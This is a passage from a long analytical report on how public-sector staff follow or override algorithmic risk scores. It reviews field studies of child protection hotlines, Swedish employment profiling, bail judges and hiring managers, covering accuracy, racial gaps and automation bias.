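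### Tools that should not exist

Abolitionists think some tools are unacceptable however well they perform. Green takes this view of facial recognition in policing, where greater accuracy would also mean more effective surveillance. Better human checking would make matters worse in one respect, because critics would find it harder to argue against using the tool at all. Williams welcomed the new safeguards in his settlement but said he would prefer the police to "not use it at all".

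Scoring families is open to a similar objection. A risk score may count a family's past use of public services, such as drug treatment or housing support, so it has more data on parents who rely on the state. Saxena and Guha cite research criticising the Allegheny tool for combining scores across a household, which can make people "risky by association". An override spares one family an investigation, but their records stay in the system and can raise their score the next time someone calls about them.

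Los Angeles County and Illinois shut down earlier family risk scoring programmes because of poor outcomes and racial bias, and Oregon dropped its tool in June 2022. These decisions show that an agency can manage without a particular score. To show that no family risk score should exist, abolitionists need an objection that would apply even to an accurate and unbiased one.

Scores could harm families if they lead to more investigations, because investigations themselves may be harmful. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a study of US child protection data from 2010 to 2023, found that adopting an algorithm did not increase the number of investigations. But the share in which investigators confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially, so more families may be investigated needlessly.

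Dropping the score also leaves the hotline with the same calls to sort, and workers' unaided judgement is inconsistent. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can make other changes too. It could spend the money on childcare and debt advice, which might protect more children than a better ranking would. That is a good argument about the budget, but the screener still has to decide which of today's calls need a visit.

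### Rare faults, urgent cases and slow reviews

Tests before launch will miss rare faults. If a score goes badly wrong in 1 of every 2,000 cases, a trial of 500 cases has a 78% chance of including none. A hotline that makes 80 decisions a day would have one about every 25 days. Systems and their surroundings also change, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) criticises the assumption in older forms of oversight that an assessment at one point in time is enough. Green's continued monitoring would catch faults that recur, but usually only after they have hurt someone.

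Monitoring also doesn't help in an emergency. If a violent man has just moved in with the nine-year-old in Allegheny County, a supervisor must be able to send an investigator that afternoon. Green does not propose to take this power away, but he objects to agencies using it to excuse a system that is not fit for the job.

Green could accept emergency overrides and still argue that people are bad at spotting an algorithm's errors, because noticing that a caller has just reported something the score leaves out is much easier than judging whether a score of 14 should have been 11. If he does accept them, his position is close to that of people who favour limited overrides. The main difference is that under his scheme the agency could not offer the override as proof that the score is safe, and a worker who failed to use it would take less of the blame.

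Institutional remedies are also slow. Williams waited from 2020 until June 2024 for a settlement. The settlement put the police under a federal court's supervision for four years, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The department says three people must now sign off before investigators can use a match, so part of its own answer was to add more human checks.

Green criticises appeals against automated decisions because people have to know that they can appeal, and the harm continues while they wait. Approval before launch may spare some people that wait, but it does not help people the system has already harmed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to review government decisions, on the grounds that it is cheap and that the alternative is often no review at all. An AI reviewer could find wrongly stopped benefits sooner than a court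 would, but it would also need testing, and it might repeat the original mistake if it relied on the same records. A simpler measure is to keep paying a benefit until someone has looked at the complaint. Child protection has no equivalent, because delaying an investigation while a parent appeals could leave a child in danger.

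## Whether staff improve on the rule when they depart from it

If supervisors can order a visit that a score would rule out, some of the added visits will find a child in danger and others will only frighten a family. Much of the argument about overrides depends on the proportion of each. When all mistakes count equally, staff improve on a rule only if more than half of the decisions they reverse were wrong. Economists have found a way to estimate whether staff improve on a rule from the ordinary records of courts and employment offices.

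### Outcomes that nobody sees

An employment service that sends a man on a course never learns whether he would have found a job without it, and a court that jails a woman before trial never learns whether she would have turned up if released. This is called the selective labels problem. The records contain outcomes only for cases decided one way, so they cannot directly show how a rule that decided differently would have done. Researchers also cannot use the average outcome of the recorded cases for the missing ones, because staff chose which cases to decide each way. If they chose with any skill, the two groups differ.

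Randomly assigning cases to staff offers a way round this problem. Suppose a tool would leave 800 of every 1,000 jobseekers to search for work alone and send the other 200 to a programme. To judge the tool, a researcher needs to know how many of the 800 would have found work alone, but caseworkers put some of them into programmes. Caseworker A lets 70% of this group search alone, and 60% of those people find jobs. Caseworker B lets 80% search alone, of whom 59% find jobs, and caseworker C lets 90%, of whom 58% do. Because cases were assigned at random, all three saw similar people. The researcher can therefore extend the trend to a caseworker who let the whole group search alone, which gives an estimate of 57% for the tool. Averaging the recorded outcomes would have given 59% and overstated the tool's performance.

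Now suppose caseworker D also leaves 800 of 1,000 people alone but picks them herself, and 55% of them find work, two percentage points less than with the tool's choices. She and the tool left the same number of people alone, so the difference cannot come from her assigning more people to programmes.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed this method to study bail judges. Its weak point is the assumption that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient people in the data. But without random assignment, they could only have assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anything from 0% to 98%.

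### Caseworkers and a profiling tool in Sweden

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied the method to the Swedish Public Employment Service. A profiling tool there recommends either independent job search or a programme, such as coaching, vocational training or language classes. Newly unemployed people book a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, and the booking system spreads the meetings among caseworkers in no particular order. Rambjer checked that this was close to random and found that jobseekers' age, disability and education were strongly related to their scores from the tool but hardly at all to the kind of caseworker they met. Other organisations provide the coaching and a separate unit monitors people's job search, so caseworkers affect jobseekers mainly by choosing between job search and a programme. The study covers 130,705 decisions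 by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

The tool used 26 facts to predict whether someone would find work within six months. It classified only 68% of people correctly, compared with 57% expected by chance. The agency had little reliable data on individuals, so the tool relied heavily on the characteristics of their postcodes. Caseworkers saw the tool's recommendation but not the score. They could also ask people about their health, their plans and how many jobs they meant to apply for, so they should have been able to improve on the tool fairly easily.

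Caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in 13.5% of cases. They rejected about 9% of its recommendations for independent search and more than half of its much rarer recommendations for a programme. Overall, they gave more people help than the tool recommended, leaving 87.4% to search alone rather than 91%.

The government had given the agency two aims, which Rambjer measured separately. One was to give programmes to the people in most need, those least likely to find work on their own. The other was to raise total employment, which means choosing the people a programme would help most. These may be different people, as with the family support service that prevented more removals among families at lower risk. A caseworker might therefore have a good reason for doing worse than the tool at selecting people in need, if the people they chose instead would benefit more from a programme.

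On need, caseworkers did worse. Among the people they left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool. They were not choosing blindly, since 71% did better than a random choice, and on average they beat one by half a point. (One sentence in the paper puts them half a point below random, but its table and its other figures put them above.)

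The agency's managers had also made the tool worse. They turned its scores into recommendations using cut-offs that depended on how long a person had been unemployed, which moved programme places towards the long-term unemployed and away from newly unemployed people with poor prospects. Recommendations based on the raw scores would have done about a point better on need. This one policy choice therefore worsened performance on need by nearly as much as all the caseworkers' departures did, although the managers may have wanted to favour the long-term unemployed.

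Rambjer estimated the effect on total employment by comparing people who happened to meet caseworkers with different habits. Employment within six months was about 1.4 percentage points lower with a caseworker who departed from the tool at the average rate than it would have been with one who never did. After a year the estimated loss was about half as large and could have been due to chance, although earnings were still about 3% lower. People search less while they are in a programme, which might explain an early loss, but the result was similar when Rambjer left out everyone who was in one at the time of the follow-up. The main analysis stops after a year, which is a short time for vocational training to improve employment or earnings.

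Caseworkers may have made poor forecasts, or they may have had a different goal. Rambjer could partly separate these explanations because caseworkers had to give a reason whenever they overruled a recommendation for help with job search. Among people they described as likely to find work anyway, the share who did so within six months was 6.8 percentage points above the average of 55.6%. Only 47 caseworkers gave this reason, and they may have been unusually careful in cases they had to justify, but their forecasts evidently had some predictive value. Caseworkers did best when they had a plain fact to go on, similar to the broken leg in Meehl's example. People who already had some work, or a job starting soon, found full-time employment at a rate 23.5 percentage points above the average.

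Caseworkers also excused people for reasons that had little to do with forecasting. Employment among those excused because they did not want the programme was 32 points below average. The agency told caseworkers to take preferences into account, and some may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel, since a refusal could lead to a benefit sanction. Caseworkers also excused people who sat on a company's board or were already getting help from a body funded by employers and unions. Employment in both groups was about 17 points below average, so these decisions look poor when judged by need. But the agency's own criteria made such people ineligible, which the tool did not take into account, so some of what looks like bad discretion was staff applying another rule.

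Rambjer suggests that caseworkers tried to send people to programmes that would help them but misjudged who would benefit. That would explain why they did worse on both aims, but so would eligibility rules and jobseekers' wishes. The distinction matters for policy because an agency can put the eligibility rules into the tool and then assess its caseworkers' remaining departures.

The caseworkers who did better than the tool on need were no more experienced or better paid than the others, and they departed from it less often. Of the people they saw, 42.7% were employed within six months, compared with 37.5% for the other caseworkers. Part of that gap results from Rambjer's method, which sorted caseworkers by the employment of the people they left to search alone, who were most of their caseload. Among the people the first group sent to programmes, employment after a year was lower.

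### Bail judges and hiring managers

Bail is a cleaner test than sentencing because the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had only one lawful aim. The law in their large mid-Atlantic US city directs them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct before trial (missed court dates and new arrests). At sentencing, a judge may weigh several aims, and a score that predicts reoffending covers only some of them.

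The city's tool grades the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommends detaining everyone who scores 6, about 16% of defendants. Judges may overrule it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the 62 judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done if it had released the same number of people. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the tool, an increase of about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing whom to release by lottery. If the court had released everybody, about 14.7% would have missed court or been rearrested, compared with 15.9% of the people the judges chose to release. The comparison with a lottery is much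 less certain than the one with the tool, because the estimate for releasing everybody could easily be a percentage point too low.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. Experience, gender, race, politics and legal training did not distinguish the better judges, who overruled the tool about as often as the others. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but one weak association is not very surprising when researchers test eight characteristics.

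The judges differed mainly in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct among those they released. The contrast between the groups is less sharp than it sounds, because the "high-skill" group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90%. Some of its members probably did worse than the tool too.

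Closer public scrutiny did not make judges use the tool better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing a competitive re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

The bail court is a limited guide to social work because the judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes. The comparison is reasonable for a hotline screener, who also decides without meeting the family, but less so for a care assessor who has watched someone try to get out of the bath. The result still counts against the idea that qualified people generally use extra information well, since the reports contained plenty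 of information that the tool did not use.

Similar evidence comes from private employers. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), and hiring managers could overrule it. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better grade was available. They then adjusted for the number and mix of applicants, since a manager with only green applicants cannot make an exception.

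Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. That is only six or seven days for the typical worker, who stayed 99 days, but turnover was expensive for these firms because new hires spent their first weeks in paid training. In the firms that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers, which suggests they were not trading longer stays for talent.

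This evidence is weaker than the Swedish or bail results because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. The records also leave out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers reduced but did not remove this problem by averaging each manager's exceptions over many groups of applicants. Managers might also have had good reasons for their exceptions, such as an unusually weak set of green applicants or knowledge that the test lacked. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Yellow and green applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red one did. For green applicants passed over for a yellow one, the difference was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

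### When the score itself is wrong

In Sweden, the bail court and the firms, the rule was working as its designers intended. Overrides may be more valuable when the rule malfunctions, as happened by accident in Allegheny County. After the county introduced its screening tool, a fault in the database queries returned zero for some facts about a family. Screeners therefore saw miscalculated scores, which were usually off by a little and sometimes by a lot. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was miscalculated, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

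In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared 12,680 referrals from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from afterwards, leaving out reports that the county had to investigate by law. They first checked that staff were using the tool, since a score can't mislead people who ignore it. The share of referrals investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that should have carried the tool's high-risk flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

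When a family's displayed score was too low, the odds that staff would investigate were about 70% higher than for families with the same correct score, displayed accurately. These investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, because the odds that the county would offer the family services or reopen an earlier case were nearly three times as high. When the fault hid a high-risk flag, staff investigated just as often as when the flag appeared.

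Staff may have been worse at resisting false alarms. Referrals that wrongly carried a high-risk flag led to more investigations, and those investigations were less likely to result in services. But there were only 41 such referrals, too few to be sure. If the pattern is real, it fits a default that makes dismissal harder than investigation. Fogliato and colleagues also describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges became more lenient when the mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. In both places, the direction of the mistake seems to have affected how well people corrected it.

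The screeners had an advantage over the faulty tool because they could hear or read what the caller had reported and open the county's records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a family's earlier referrals as zero, they could still find the true number on another screen. Many had also learned the job before the tool arrived and knew how to read those records. An agency that hides the underlying data to save time, or trains new staff only on the score, could lose this protection against the tool's errors without noticing.

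Other departures improve on the rule because staff pursue a goal that it leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of shop managers who overrode an automatic ordering system. The managers could do better than the system by considering the cost of handling goods in the store, which it ignored.

An important weakness of the Allegheny study is that the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts the score of a family with a long history more than that of a family with none. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been more worrying in ways that the correct score would also have missed. The researchers looked at what investigators found partly for this reason, but the same agency decides whether to offer services. Nobody has been able to reproduce the fault, so the researchers could not estimate how it would have changed the scores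 of earlier referrals.

Even taken at face value, the result shows only that staff can resist a faulty score, whereas the Swedish and bail studies measured whether staff improve on a working one. The result still helps the case for letting staff override, since no agency knows in advance when its software will fail, but it does not show how often they should override when the software is working.

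### Gaps between groups

Overrides can also change who bears the burden of a rule's decisions, even if they do not make the decisions more accurate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares what staff at the same hotline decided from August 2016 to July 2018 with what would have happened if the county had always followed the tool. Under the tool alone, the county would have investigated a share of Black children 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The actual gap was 9 points.

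Cheng and colleagues also watched screeners at work and interviewed them. Screeners considered everything they knew about a referral and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. They were worse than the tool at predicting removals and repeat reports, but they were not mainly trying to predict those outcomes. The researchers conclude that comparing accuracy alone would be misleading because the staff were making a different kind of decision.

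Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern using a slightly different comparison. If the tool had selected the same number of referrals as the staff did, the county would have investigated 66% of those involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. The staff investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The gap had also been 9 points before the county adopted the tool, when the figures were 68% and 59%, so staff kept the tool from widening it but did little to narrow it.

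Among referrals with the same score and type of allegation, screeners were more likely to investigate if one of the children was Black, both before and after the tool was introduced. The data therefore do not support the idea that screeners noticed the tool was too hard on Black families and corrected for it. The racial gap in investigations was smaller than it would have been under the tool alone because screeners also considered other factors, which differed less between the groups.

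Even random departures from the tool can narrow the gap this way. Suppose the county had followed the tool but reversed one in five of its decisions at random. It would then have investigated 59.6% of the referrals involving a Black child (80% of the 66% that the tool picked, plus 20% of the 34% that it did not) and 50.6% of the others. The gap would have been 9 points, the same as under the staff's decisions. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence of good judgement. A narrower gap may still matter to the families, since an investigation is frightening and intrusive whether or not the official had a good reason for it.

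Departures widen a gap between groups when staff make them more often against the group that already fares worse. Suppose a tool recommends release for 70% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants. If judges reject a tenth of those recommendations for white defendants and a fifth for Black defendants, they will release 63% and 48%. The gap grows from 10 points to 15, even if every judge believes each override was justified.

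Something like this seems to have happened in the bail hearings that the economist Alex Albright studied in 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues, once judges received a risk score, their decisions were more racially unequal than their earlier decisions and than the score's recommendations. Fogliato and colleagues report two reasons. Judges overruled low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from lenient ones. The second reason would widen the gap across the state even if every judge treated Black and white defendants in their own court alike.

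Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the advice takes less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, a judge who overrules a lenient recommendation gives up that protection, and it is worrying that judges did this more often when the defendant was Black.

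Uneven use of scores can also cancel their expected benefits. Simulations had suggested that bail scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail, but Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence from Megan Stevenson, Jennifer Doleac and others that such reductions have rarely happened, largely because judges vary so much in whether they follow the scores. Defendants' outcomes then depend again on which judge hears the case, which is the inconsistency the scores were meant to remove.

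Among the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied, the more accurate ones tended to be fairer. The researchers measured fairness by comparing the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk of misconduct, which is a better test than comparing raw rates. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap between these rates than the tool did. An agency that could identify its best decision-makers might therefore improve on the tool in both accuracy and fairness, but the estimates for most judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones individually.

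The Swedish tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, and Rambjer found that the difference was larger than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers closed most of this gap, sending 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives to programmes. But natives were then less likely to have a job after six months, by about 1.6 percentage points at the average rate of departure from the tool's recommendations, while immigrants' employment did not clearly change.

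The same caseworkers reversed and widened another gap, between women and men. The tool had recommended programmes for 9.7% of women and 8.4% of men, but caseworkers sent 12.3% of women and 14.3% of men to them. Whether discretion is fairer than a rule therefore depends on the gap in the rule's own recommendations and on whose cases staff change. An agency can find out both by counting its overrides for each group.

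### How far laboratory results carry over

There are still few field studies of overrides, but many experiments on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), cited by Wilson and colleagues, reviewed such experiments and found that combining person and machine helped where the person was better than the machine and did harm where the machine was better.

The field studies fit this pattern reasonably well. The Swedish profiling tool and the bail tool ranked people better than most of the staff did, and departures from them made matters worse. In Allegheny County, a screener with the correct records had better information than the tool, which was reading zeros, and the departures seem to have helped. Staff rarely know which situation they are in, because a faulty score looks exactly like a sound one.

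The experimental results may not apply directly to a public office. An experimenter usually needs a task with a known right answer, which excludes many of the decisions that social workers find hardest. Volunteers also bear none of the consequences of their decisions. Fogliato and colleagues doubt that screeners would respond to an invented call as they do to a real allegation of abuse, and note that it would be unethical to test this by giving them wrong scores about real children.

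Experiments that leave out the background to a case may underestimate what staff can add. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. But volunteers have no queue of calls and no supervisor asking why they disagreed with the computer, so experiments may also overestimate how carefully busy staff will check it.

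Randomised trials in working agencies avoid much of this. SOFI's *New Working Paper* describes one in child protection, in which giving staff access to an algorithm reduced maltreatment-related hospital admissions. Such a trial compares staff who can see the algorithm's score with staff who cannot. To test directly whether the score would do better without the staff, an agency would have to decide some cases by the score alone. An employment service could reasonably try this with places on a coaching course, but it is hard to imagine a county agreeing to it for reports of child abuse.

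## What a risk score does to staff judgement

An agency that cannot decide by score alone can still test how seeing a score changes staff decisions. Researchers have run randomised trials of this in three child protection agencies in the United States. In Larimer County, Colorado, hospital admissions fell. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care. In Douglas County, Colorado, staff mostly worked as before.

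### Screening teams in Larimer County

Teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning in Larimer County to review the latest reports of abuse and neglect. They read each report aloud, look up the family's records and must all agree on whether to send an investigator, which they do in about 30% of cases. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial there that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The first time someone reported a household, a lottery decided whether the team could see its risk score, and the result also applied to any later reports about that household.

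The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from home, as Allegheny County's does. It is based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and leaves out the new allegation. Workers could look up nearly all of the same records themselves, so the score summarized the records but added very little new information. Workers were free to ignore it, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

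Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the teams did not see, to measure harm to children. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergencies, into one index. When teams had the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.10. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, but the confidence interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

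This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that the score helped. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was clear on its own. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes before the trial but had not settled how to combine them, and a simpler count of visits in any of the six categories gave a weaker result, which chance alone would produce about one time in ten. They also had not planned to test for the most striking finding, a 60% fall in the share of children with the most extreme records of harm. Technical failures provided a useful check, because staff tried to open the score and could not for 11% of the children in the group with scores, and those children did no better than children in the other group.

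Teams did not send more investigators to families with high scores, which would have been the obvious explanation. Families with high and low scores were about equally likely to get a visit, with or without the tool. An earlier draft of the paper reported a slight shift away from high-scoring families, but the shift disappeared once the researchers removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the score.

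Teams had good reasons not to follow the score. A family with a long record gets a high score even if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse under state law. Within the previous year, investigators had also already visited 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have achieved little.

The teams did get better at choosing whom to visit. The lottery made the two groups of families alike, so the researchers could compare the children whom teams dismissed. Children dismissed by a team with the score later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than children dismissed by a team without it. The county had done little or nothing for either group, so the teams with the score had probably dismissed safer children, although this difference could also be chance. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they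 visited when the team had seen it and on 6% when the team had not. The number of visits stayed the same, which suggests that teams moved some visits from safer children to children in more danger.

The teams' notes suggest how they did it. With the score available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. For example, a team that sees a score of 18 for a family with old drug problems might ask whether the latest report describes a relapse or only repeats what was already known. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Word counts are indirect evidence,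 though, and Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have prompted teams to think about the family's past.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the score's favour, that children whom staff had visited but the score would have dismissed would have fared just as well without the visit. Even so, the score alone did no better than staff who could see it. A default like Allegheny County's would not have added much either. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams dismissed went on to have a harm index nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1, so teams using it were already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit.

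The trial's results on race are encouraging but rest on only 170 Black children. Teams that could not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than a low-scoring child who was not Black, while teams that could see it investigated both at similar rates. Seeing a low score may have led teams to compare the child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Some of the groups compared had just over 20 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

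### Supervisors in Northampton County

In Northampton County, supervisors saw the score when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, with the score added to the usual case records at random. When supervisors had the score, foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Children whose supervisors had the score also had fewer later maltreatment reports.

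Removal can harm a child too, so more placements are not in themselves a benefit. If the score predicts removal, as such scores usually do, officials who act on it help make the prediction come true. Allegheny County avoids this by hiding the score from investigators and caseworkers once the hotline has made its decision.

The fall in later reports is better evidence that children were safer, but it is also imperfect, because a report requires somebody to notice a child and call, and a child in foster care lives among different adults. In Larimer County, repeat reports did not clearly fall even though hospital visits did. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from schools rose by 7.6%, but either change could have been due to chance. Hospital records are a better measure because they depend less on who is watching the family.

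Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. This result is less reassuring if there were too few children in each group for the trial to detect a small increase in those gaps.

### What caseworkers said in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the Douglas County trial, in which teams again decided together whether to investigate a report. In a review of this and other trials, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the score cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to show whether children came to less harm.

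The way the researchers assigned the score made an effect on children harder to find. A lottery decided which teams had the score on a given day, so a family could come before a team without it in March and a team with it in May. If half of all meetings had the score, a family with three reports would have a 7 in 8 chance of at least one meeting with it. Few families with long histories would then be left unexposed for comparison. Larimer County's lottery avoided this problem by keeping each household in the same group.

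The Douglas trial produced a word-for-word record of staff talking about the score, which the others lack. Wildeman and three colleagues, led by Martin Eiermann, studied transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams that had the score. Caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on each report. Most were ambiguous. For example, a caller might leave out important details, or parents in a custody dispute might each accuse the other.

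Staff looked at the risk score, a number from 1 to 20, after they had discussed the case and reached a view. When the score matched their view, they said so and moved on. Middling scores irritated them because they had to choose between investigating and dismissing, and an 8 or a 12 didn't support either. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, so teams could have agreed on a level of risk that justified a visit, but they discussed only the score.

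When the score differed from their own judgement, caseworkers looked for flaws in it. They said it gave too much weight to old events, was too sensitive to alcohol, or did not account for the circumstances. One team dismissed a report on a child with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. In four other cases, staff pointed out that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

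Many of these objections were sound, since the score did leave out the current report. Others were guesses, as when caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, though the Douglas tool did not use criminal records. It is more worrying that the researchers never saw anyone criticise a score that agreed with the team, because a tool that leaves out a new injury can also be wrong when it supports a dismissal.

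The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team was about to dismiss a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but a score of 16 led them to take the uncertainty about a child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact the colleagues who already had the family's case. Both changes were towards more intervention, as one would expect if staff fear missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit.

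Wildeman and colleagues also found no relationship between higher scores and more investigations, which they took as confirmation that the score rarely led staff to reconsider. But Larimer County's teams showed no such relationship either, even though the score seems to have improved decisions there by changing what people discussed. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they show the discussion itself, most of which the Douglas County team had usually finished before anyone looked at the score.

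### Why similar scores had different effects

The Larimer and Douglas tools both came from Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre in New Zealand, predicted removal within two years, and were given to teams of social workers in the same state. Teamwork alone therefore can't explain why one trial found a benefit and the other did not. Part of the difference may not be real, because the Douglas trial could have missed a benefit as large as Larimer's.

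Timing is the most promising explanation. In Larimer County, a worker opened the score after the team had heard the allegation but before it deliberated. In Douglas County, staff reached a view first and then checked it against the score. People who have just agreed on a decision have a reason to defend it, while people who are still undecided can use the score to choose what to ask next. No trial has randomly varied the order, although an agency could do so cheaply. Showing the score late also has the advantage of letting staff first form a judgement without its influence.

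Training may also have mattered. Larimer's staff practised on examples meant to stop them deciding by the score alone, such as a child with no record and a clear allegation of sexual abuse. At the end of the trial, supervisors could still correctly explain that the score only summarised the family's history. Douglas staff had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials. Others, like Allegheny County's screeners, did not know which records the tool used.

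High scores led to more intervention in Northampton but not in Larimer, possibly because the staff were making different decisions. A hotline team has to answer a narrow question about a new allegation, and the law settles part of it. Northampton's supervisors were deciding how closely to watch a case, so they had more room to act on a general warning about the family.

Individuals may also respond to a score differently from teams, though the trials provide little evidence on this. Grimon and Mills found that the score narrowed some gaps between groups of children more when the team was larger, but workers were not randomly assigned to teams. A larger team is more likely to include someone who objects when colleagues explain a score away, and also someone who has a strong opinion before the discussion starts.

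Experience may also affect how closely staff follow a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that the decisions of less experienced staff matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked there before the tool arrived. The senior staff also sent out investigators far more often than less experienced staff did in cases with the same score and similar features. They may have followed the score less because they distrusted it, or because they had always been more cautious.

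A fourth study shows how small the effect of a score can be. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western county where a technical fault let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared the two kinds of meeting using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person in one report. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and gave more of the remaining families a less intrusive kind of assessment. Their handling of high-risk reports did not change. This is almost the reverse of Northampton, where the score mattered for high-risk reports, and it suggests that an agency cannot safely assume that results from elsewhere will apply to it.

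### Automation bias and selective adherence

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output despite having information that shows it is wrong, and selective adherence when they follow its advice only if it fits what they already believe. The Douglas transcripts contain little sign of automation bias but some behaviour that looks like selective adherence. Because many of the caseworkers' objections were reasonable, the transcripts can't show how much of their resistance was bias. An experiment can do this better because the researchers control the advice and the evidence against it.

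Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands and published them in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants had to decide about renewing teachers' contracts. They received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. If people trust machines too much, those who thought the advice came from an algorithm should have followed it more often.

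In three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people might defer too much to any official-looking prediction. Someone who loses a job because of a bad prediction is no better off if the decision-maker would have trusted a human expert just as readily.

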